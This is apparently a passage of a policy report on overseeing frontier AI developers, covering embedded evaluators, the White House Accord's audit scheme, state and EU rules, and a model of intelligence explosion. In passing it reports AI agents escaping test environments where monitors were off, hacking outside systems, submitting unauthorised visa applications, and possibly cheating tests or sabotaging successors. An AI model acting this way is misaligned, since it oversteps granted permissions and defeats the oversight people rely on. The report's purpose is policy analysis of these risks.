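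| OpenAI and METR | Samples and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further assessment of monitors under discussion | Independent publication, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Findings for the company and the public, under the same general terms |
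| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published as work proceeds |

OpenAI's terms also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But employees may be the only source on how a team applies a rule in practice, so OpenAI can keep some of the best evidence about working habits out of the reports.

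NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI said the pilots fulfilled its commitment under the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks this claim is plausible but also suspects OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

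### Three objections

Critics can fairly complain that "embedded" has no settled meaning. Companies use the word for both a six-person team with employee-like access and a six-week review of one set of tests. Apollo calls its work *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which implies that the work is not yet embedded evaluation. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. A workable definition, based on Charnock and colleagues' comparison with internal staff, is that evaluators are embedded if they can see what the company's own risk assessors can see. OpenAI's pilots do not meet this definition.

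On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo could say this openly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers at least know how cautiously to treat the eventual reports.

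Redaction is a more serious problem for the study of AI research automation than for most other subjects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the best evidence of how AI speeds up research will often be what competitors want to copy. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion would be most useful for evidence of that kind.

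METR replies that it could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redaction also did not stop METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic on an embarrassing point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

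Gyges objects that evaluators depend too much on their hosts. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

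Evaluators have taken some steps to protect their independence. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Apollo Research bars staff from assessing companies in which they have a financial interest. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and having colleagues outside the company review their findings. They warn against banning everyone with past ties to a developer, because few people have the necessary skills. More money may increase the number of people who do. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. But that money would come from a company under evaluation and its commercial partner, and none of these measures stops a host company from withdrawing access.

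### Why METR's staff are not bank examiners

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for his proposal, and Anthropic has likened METR's team to resident bank examiners. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks it supervises, those with assets above $500 billion. These examiners learn how a bank works and can investigate changes as they happen. Embedded evaluators are meant to offer the same advantages, and this part of the comparison is sound.

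The comparison fails because bank examiners have legal authority, while METR's staff have only the rights that Anthropic grants them. Bank examiners are public employees. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. A bank cannot dismiss them over a finding it dislikes. The law also makes certain senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work for a bank they supervised, whereas an AI evaluator faces such a restriction only if a contract contains one.

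Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are largely confidential, evaluators can publish their findings and so put some pressure on a company even without legal powers. That pressure may be enough when a problem is easy to fix, like the monitoring bug that Anthropic fixed in a day. It is less likely to work if evaluators recommend that a company pause a training run or take permissions away from the agents that do much of its research, because the company would then lose time to its rivals.

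### How a public body could take part

A government could give embedded evaluators some of the authority they lack without sending a full team of its own inspectors. It could appoint them, accredit them or add officials to their teams.

If a public body appointed the evaluators, a company could not pick a lenient one or dismiss a troublesome one. AISI or CAISI could start by adding a clause to its memorandum with a developer that commits the developer to host a team the institute selects. In international nuclear inspection, states must consent to the individual inspectors assigned to them. A developer could similarly protect its secrets by objecting to a particular evaluator, say one about to join a competitor, without escaping evaluation. The institute would also have to pay for the work or collect the money from developers. METR and Redwood Research's six-day investigation at OpenAI used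 about $400,000 worth of AI processing, not counting salaries. A developer could still cancel the memorandum until a law required companies to accept appointed evaluators.

Accreditation would require less of both sides. A public body would set conditions and list the evaluators that met them, a role that would suit CAISI as part of a standards agency. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry body, has proposed minimum conditions that officials could build on. Drawing on its work, Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators should control the content of their reports, disclose conflicts of interest, and refuse payments that depend on what they find. Registered US audit firms already have to describe in writing any relationship that might affect their independence before they accept a client. But even an evaluator that meets such conditions will produce a narrow report if its access is narrow.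 The public body would therefore do better to accredit each arrangement as well as the organisation, and to reserve the word "embedded" for arrangements that give evaluators the same access as internal risk assessors.

Officials could also join a private team. Mixed teams have a precedent in banking, where the European Central Bank's inspection teams can include outside members who sign individual confidentiality agreements. AISI already has specialists who attack companies' monitors. An official on the team could read the evidence that a company redacts from the public report and confirm whether the conclusions follow from it. This would answer much of the objection about redaction, because the company says it fears that other developers will learn from the evidence, and a government does not compete with it. The official would need to keep the material secure.

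Companies and their staff may speak less freely with an official in the room, especially one whose colleagues could pass information to a regulator. After September's dispute over new models, the White House might object even more strongly to British officials from AISI reading research records at American companies. CAISI would be the easier choice for those companies and could share conclusions with AISI where both governments agreed.

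Government could have a more limited role, receiving warnings from evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take particularly serious concerns to a government body once a company's board has failed to deal with them. The evaluator would send a largely unredacted report, under an agreement that named the recipient and set the threshold in advance. AISI or CAISI could then brief ministers or the White House on evidence that the evaluator was not free to publish. Charnock and colleagues admit that the possibility of such reports may deter companies while assessments remain voluntary.

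## The case for company controls checked by hired auditors

Embedded evaluators work only with a company's permission, and the Trump administration has not proposed to change that. It wants each frontier developer to control its own models, hire an outside auditor to check the controls, and have independent directors read the audit results. The government would stay in contact with the companies and pursue people who misuse AI, but it would not license models or write safety rules for the companies.

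One reason is that developers know their own systems best. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump, after meeting company leaders on 29 September 2026, told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. The engineers who train a model know which systems it can reach, and they are usually the first to notice odd behaviour. They can also change a control faster than a legislature can change a law. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force.

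The other reason is that American developers would lose time to their Chinese competitors if they had to wait for official approval. *Winning the Race* (2025), the White House's AI action plan, calls American technological dominance "a national security imperative". Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified cyber benchmark, therefore creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement, as Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* points out.

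Checking a control is easier than judging a model, so Trump's point about complexity seems weaker against hired auditors, even though they are also outsiders. An auditor can find out whether a monitor covers every agent's activity, and whether anyone responds to its alarms, without being able to predict what the model will do next.

Company controls also have two advantages over the government tests and embedded assessments described so far. They can run all the time, including during training, whereas an outside test shows how a model behaved when it was tested. And a company's directors can order its managers to stop a training run, which neither METR nor AISI can do.

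### The four commitments of the White House Accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It consists of one page of text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

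1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and must keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
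3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent organisation assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows how the layers could work together. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests from which its agents escaped. Under the Accord, an internal team should notice such a gap. If the team missed it, the external auditor could still find it, and the directors would then ask whether managers had closed it.

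The Accord's signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft has testing agreements with both the American and British institutes. Twelve developers had published safety policies by December 2025, so the Accord covers at most half of them.

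Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Courts can enforce a constitution, but the White House announced no means of enforcing the Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said AI companies should police themselves. "Morally binding" seems to mean that a company that breaks its word will embarrass itself in front of the president, its competitors and the public. That could matter to a company that wants government contracts, but only as long as the president cares about the promise.

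### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. He did not specify its powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson and undersecretary of defence Emil Michael. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

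The Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The advisers will assess risks to computer systems and vital infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

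*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules but divided up some practical work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated", though they have no published power to punish either.

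The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the Force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

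These dates make the Accord easier to check. By New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask a signatory for the name of its auditor, and OpenAI already presents its embedded assessors as fulfilling the commitment. But the deadline for appointing an auditor falls a month before the standards are due, so a company may have to hire one before it can explain what the audit will involve. The companies also have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor.

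### Whether the Accord covers AI research automation

Neither the four commitments nor the December deadlines mention AI research automation or a company's internal use of its models, but some of the language is broad enough to help. The controls apply during training, well before a product launch, and the phrase "areas like" leaves room for dangers beyond the three it introduces. If a research agent broke out of its test environment or took passwords it did not need, it would be entering technical systems in an unintended way.

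A company may use a model to run experiments after training it but before releasing it to the public. Many researchers would call this internal deployment. The Accord does not define deployment, so a company could take the word to mean public release and exclude those experiments from the required monitoring.

Even on a generous reading, an audit of whether controls work "as intended" covers only misbehaviour. The auditor has no reason to ask how much of the research is done by agents, how fast the work is accelerating, or whether staff still understand it. A company that intended to hand most of its research to AI systems could easily pass, as long as the systems stayed within the permissions it had given them.

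The companies could close part of this gap themselves. The signatories could copy the thresholds for automated AI research from developers' published safety policies into the minimum standards due in January. An auditor could then check whether a model had crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the company had taken the precautions it promised. METR has already found it plausible that Anthropic's models crossed such a threshold, so the auditor would have an unresolved case to decide. The science advisers could also take up the subject under "model control and accountability".

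### How the audits compare with financial audits

Financial auditors of large American listed companies examine both the accounts and the controls meant to keep errors out of them. The Accord calls for a similar check of AI controls. But most of what makes a financial audit useful to outsiders comes from law and from bodies that the audited company does not run.

| | Audit under the Accord | Audit of a large US listed company |
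|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The company, with no rule on whether managers or directors choose | A board committee made up of independent directors |
| Standard | Whether controls work as the company intended | Accounting and auditing standards set outside the company |
| Who reads the report | The board committee, with no duty to publish | Investors, regulators and anyone else, in the annual report |
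| Completion date | None | Before a legal deadline for filing the annual report |
| Oversight of the auditor | None | An inspection body created by Congress |

The difference in standards matters most. Two accountants who examine the same books should reach similar conclusions about whether they follow accounting rules. AI auditors instead check whether controls work as each company intended, so they might reach the same finding at a company that reviews every serious alarm and at one that reviews only a tenth of them. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually make audits comparable, but the companies being audited would write the standards.

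People outside the company also learn little from the audit. In remarks quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Zuckerberg said the aim was to give the American people and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. It's hard to see how a report that only directors must read would give them that confidence. A company could announce that an auditor had found its controls sound without revealing which controls the auditor examined or what exceptions it found. METR negotiated publishing rights with Anthropic that go further than the Accord requires.

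In both kinds of audit the company pays the auditor, or can at least end the relationship, so the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. American accounting, which largely regulated itself until 2001, shows the risk. That year the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave independent directors control over the auditor's appointment and created a body to inspect audit firms. The Accord adopts the independent committee from that system but not the inspection body.

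### Who would enforce the Accord

Critics object that a company faces no penalty if it misses a deadline, hires a weak auditor or ignores the auditor's report, and that no agency is responsible for finding out. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. He thinks the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on the public, so developers have too little reason to correct themselves. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, OpenAI's problem was that managers did not act on what their staff knew, and they might have ignored a second internal team too.

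The Accord's defenders can reply that this is why it gives independent directors a role. Staff and auditors could warn the directors without going through the executives, and directors who had received a written warning could not later claim not to have known. How well this works will depend on the board, since a founder who controls most of the shareholder votes can replace directors who cause trouble.

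Defenders can also point out that existing law punishes some failures. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack and that Anthropic has warned prospective investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it might be able to pursue a company that broke a public safety promise. Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, though its chairman helps lead the Force. All these remedies come after someone has suffered harm or noticed a deception. They offer little protection against a company that accelerates its research in secret, because nobody outside the company would know there were grounds to sue.

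The Accord may also favour large firms. Google can easily afford an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but a start-up may have only a handful of directors, all of them founders or investors, and so nobody independent to form the committee. If customers or legislators later treat the signatories' standards as the norm, smaller firms will have to meet rules that their biggest competitors wrote. For now the Accord places no burden on companies that have not signed it, and a later law could exempt small developers.

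The most important reply is that the Accord is a beginning. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, and both Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it more like a finished job, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump himself still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball. But there is a good precedent for waiting, since many American companies hired auditors voluntarily before Congress required audited accounts in the 1930s. Lawmakers could learn from a few years of voluntary AI audits which controls are worth checking.

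The argument about China is also weaker against an audit law than against licensing, because an auditor can examine controls while research continues, so the law need not delay any model. However, making the current Accord legally binding would mainly require companies to do what they already intend to do. To make the audits informative, Congress would also have to decide who sets the standard, when each audit is due, and who outside the company can read it.

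## The case for reporting duties, audits and limits set by law

The Accord leaves open the possibility that its commitments will become law. Supporters of legal duties want legislatures to act soon and go further, because they expect a company under competitive pressure to stop disclosing whatever hurts it. A developer that admits its engineers no longer check most of their agents' code gives customers and investors a reason to prefer a rival, even if the rival has the same problem and keeps quiet. If the developer also explains how its agents speed up research, the rival can copy the method. A reporting duty that binds every frontier developer removes most of the advantage of keeping quiet.

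Anthropic's recent conduct suggests how much competition limits the precautions a company takes on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that the law should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, so it will accept some delay even if its competitors don't. But the legal wait Amodei proposed is at least four times as long as the one his company chose.

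Competition may also delay the public releases that most voluntary testing depends on. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies may become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since competitors could use them too. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

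### The Cambridge paper's argument for acting early

The fullest case for legal duties is in the paper on intelligence explosions that GovAI and the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy released on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Another author, Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything, but several of them know from working at AI companies what a company could report.

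They argue that governments may have to prepare before anyone can prove that an explosion is coming, and they use a simple model to show how quickly one could develop. It describes the growth of software quality, *A*, with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *E* is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software amounts to more or better researchers, so the authors assume that *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*, is above 1.

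Central estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which means each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

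These numbers are uncertain, as the authors acknowledge. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for *r* extends below 1, which would mean that progress slows instead of accelerating. The historical data come from years in which companies were also adding computing power quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements developers make after a model's main training run, so the true value of *r* could be higher.

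The policy argument does not depend on the central estimate being right. A fair chance of such an acceleration is enough, because if it happened, a government that had waited for clear evidence would have little time to pass a law. If progress became ten times faster, even a quarterly report would cover advances that now take two and a half years. The proposal is therefore for governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

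### What companies would have to report

The companies hold much of the missing evidence, so the paper asks policymakers to consider compulsory reports, in a standard form, to governments and outside auditors. To judge whether an explosion is likely, officials would need to know what limits research at each company, such as a shortage of computing power or training runs that nobody can shorten. They would also need to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI researchers, because nobody can estimate *r* well without those figures.

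Other indicators would help officials notice that an explosion had started. They include the share of research contributions that come from AI systems and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. To assess the danger of losing control, officials would ask how the company decides to give its agents more work, which high-stakes research decisions involve AI, who oversees the agents, and what incidents have occurred.

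Incident reports would need a severity threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026). Most are not known to have caused real harm. A regulator that received every case would struggle to find the important ones, but companies allowed to choose which cases to report might leave out any that embarrassed them.

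Reports alone would leave officials dependent on the companies' honesty. The paper therefore suggests that the law could require independent evaluation before a company uses a model internally, or place government auditors or accredited private ones inside certain companies. Besides bank supervision, it cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at American nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data. Auditors placed by law would have a legal right of access, which METR's team at Anthropic lacks.

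The heaviest duties would fall on companies whose systems either lead the field in AI research ability or exceed a fixed level of it. A rule that covered only the leaders would release a company from its duties when rivals overtook it, even if its agents were as capable as before. A fixed level would keep that company covered, but it would also cover more small firms as the technology spread. The proposal leaves the choice between the two criteria to policymakers.

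### Limits on automated research

The paper also suggests that governments consider setting conditions for continuing to develop or use the most capable systems. A developer might have to show that it monitors its automated research thoroughly, or consult a wider group of people before expanding that research. The law could also limit how much a company's models improve within a given period, which GovAI calls "a speed limit on capabilities growth".

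It is hard to decide what a speed limit should measure. A new model may be far better than its predecessor at mathematics but hardly better at biology, and companies can raise a test score without making a model more dangerous. The authors do not propose a unit, and they admit that even an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had earlier suggested speed limits as part of companies' own safety policies, along with a requirement that a responsible third party approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. An approval requirement does not depend on a single number, but it gives the approver a great deal of power.

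Amodei's waiting period is much easier to enforce, because an auditor could check it against two dates in a company's records. A 60-day wait would allow at most six successive generations a year, and a 90-day wait four, whereas Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. However, the rule would not limit how much each generation improved on the last. A developer might also keep improving one model with further training instead of starting a new one, which the Cambridge paper mentions as a possible way round slow training runs. A law would therefore have to treat a substantially improved version as a new model.

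The paper would also require certain evaluations and uses of automated research systems to take place in isolation, for example on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet or other outside systems. This would make it harder to steal a model, and harder for agents to break out as about 1,200 of OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. Isolation would do less about a model that sabotages its successor, because the successor would leave the network when the company released it. GovAI's summary applies isolation to AI research and development in general, but the paper's narrower version looks more practical because researchers constantly need outside software and data.

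Governments could also agree emergency procedures with data centre operators, including ways to pause particular research workloads. An operator would have to tell an automated experiment from a customer's ordinary use of a chatbot, and might need the developer's help.

All these powers could do harm. The paper warns that a government could use a badly designed mechanism to slow research at every company except one it favoured. It also counts delay as a harm, since faster AI progress might bring medical cures forward by years. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder, though appeals would slow the government's response in an emergency.

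### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028.

California and New York have nearly the same rules on developers' internal use of their AI models, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines clause by clause. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also review its safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company.

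The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* then requires the developer to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer itself specifies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) points out.

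Both laws can therefore apply to internal use, but Kwon and Casper find large gaps. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could run a model for months before deciding that the word applied. The states receive summaries, not test results or logs, and have no independent way to check them. Each company also decides which changes to a model are substantial enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains every day and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company does not have to make a new disclosure if it classed each change as minor.

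The reporting duties cover research automation even less. The summaries concern catastrophic risk, which California defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither a tenfold acceleration of research nor a gradual loss of understanding among the staff is an incident. A company could hand most of its research to agents without telling either state what share they do, provided it judged that no catastrophe would follow. The Cambridge paper similarly argues that reporting rules in general either cover internal research inadequately or specify no indicators.

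This modest reach is partly deliberate. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. In keeping with that aim, developers must disclose in the public report they issue with a new model how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it, but they need not invite any.

New York's law is stronger in two respects. Developers must register with the state and renew every two years, so officials at least know whom to ask. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, although both states require notice within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California's law, however, protects whistleblowers who work on these risks. That protection could matter more than a faster deadline if a company failed to recognise,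 or chose not to report, an incident its safety staff had noticed.

Annual audits under the Illinois law could fill the most serious gap, the lack of any independent check. An auditor could compare a developer's statements to officials with its logs. But if auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer whose framework barely mentions automation could still pass, as it could under the Accord.

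### Whether European rules cover internal use

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), it is still an open question whether those duties apply to a model that only the provider's own staff use.

The argument that the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company starts from Article 3(11), which defines "putting into service" to include supplying an AI system for one's own use. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A research agent is such a system, so Kwon and Casper conclude that this reading would cover most models in operational use inside a company.

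The main counterargument relies on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models that a provider develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer might claim that its research agents fit this description. Kwon and Casper reply that the exemption is meant for cases such as a model built to study safety, and that building the next commercial product is not purely scientific. Their reading seems better because the exemption includes the word "sole", but it remains untested.

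A separate problem is that American developers do much of their research outside Europe, so a company could argue that it has put nothing into service in the Union. Pistillo considers whether the Act might still apply because people in the Union use the system's output. If that output includes the next model, which the agents helped to build and Europeans later buy, the Act could cover research in California, though a court might well find the connection too remote.

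The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more explicit about automation than either state law. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. As Delaney and colleagues explain, the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must assess. Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is close to the information the Cambridge authors want.

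The detailed reports are due when a developer places a model on the market. If the developer keeps the model to itself, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety processes, plus a report if there is a serious incident. A company could therefore automate a great deal of research without having to describe it.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What must officials learn about research automation? | Independent check |
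|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | Nothing specific; summaries concern catastrophic risk | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, with the same gap | Nothing specific; summaries concern catastrophic risk | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Disputed | How the developer used a model to build others, once the model is on the market | None routine; the AI Office can request further documents |

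### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the Accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Any new bill must pass the Congress elected in November, which sits from January 2027, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill that put the Accord's commitments into law would be harder for him to veto.

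The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a separate federal bill introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. With the weights, officials could examine the system itself. But the bill could still miss internal use, because its ban on deploying noncompliant systems applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could automate its research for years without releasing the system, and officials might never know there was anything to request.

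The think tank IFP wants Congress to require incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, and make developers disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. Officials would learn from these routine reports what to ask for, which would make a power to demand documents much more useful.

### Gaming, leaks and outdated rules

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people treat it as a target. If stricter rules applied to companies where AI did more than half of the research, managers could classify a project as human work whenever an employee approved the result. They could also give a much better model its predecessor's name to avoid a waiting period. Officials could catch some of this by comparing several measures. For example, a company that reported little automation but spent most of its research computing on running agents would have to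 explain the mismatch. Penalties for false statements would also help. California already forbids large developers to misstate their compliance with their own frameworks, although PolicyRisk notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

These defences weaken as the stakes rise. A company has much more reason to distort a figure that could halt a training run than one that officials only read. The Cambridge paper's indicators would therefore be more trustworthy as a source of information than as automatic triggers for its limits. It would be safer to collect them from every large developer and let someone who has examined the underlying records decide on any limits.

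Companies also fear for their secrets, with good reason, since a breakdown of research spending would interest competitors and foreign spies. California lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain the redaction, and both states receive the summaries of internal risk in confidence. But officials may pass those summaries to other parts of government, and every copy adds to the risk of a leak. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential annex for details of how a company guards against its own staff, because publishing them could help a malicious employee. For the most sensitive research records, the best protection may be for auditors to read them on the company's premises and send officials only their conclusions.

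Regulators may lack the skill to interpret the reports they receive. California's summaries go to its emergency management agency, while New York registers developers with an office of its financial regulator, which has experience of supervising companies but not of training models. Accredited auditors could supply some of the expertise, and a common format would make reports easier to compare. Delaney and colleagues propose one that uses the detective's categories of means, motive and opportunity. For an AI system that might misbehave, means would include its measured contribution to research, motive would include any cheating in tests, and opportunity would cover its permissions and monitoring. If several companies reported this way, even a small office could notice that one developer gave its agents far more freedom than the others did, though it would still have trouble telling whether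 a developer's claims about its monitoring were true.

The objection about the pace of change is harder to answer. A legislature may take years to amend a law, and by then the indicators it chose may no longer describe how companies do research. Lawmakers could write the duty to report into the statute and let an agency revise the list of indicators. They could also require reports after specific events instead of on fixed dates. The EU's code already requires new evaluations after certain changes in computing power or in the tools a model can use. Delaney and colleagues want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

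The word "substantially" still lets the company decide when the duty applies. A law could reduce that discretion by naming events that an auditor can find in the logs, such as the first time an agent receives permission to start a large training run. The agency would have to keep adding to the list, since agents will take on work that the law's drafters didn't think to include.

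## The case for state capacity and resilience before limits

A limit on automated research does little unless some agency can check whether companies obey it. No American agency could do that reliably today. Some analysts conclude that governments should first learn to follow what developers are doing and to cope with the effects of AI systems. They think governments should restrict AI research only when there is strong evidence of danger.

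Slowing research could also delay new medical treatments and economic growth, and a limit that applied only to American companies would help Chinese developers catch up.

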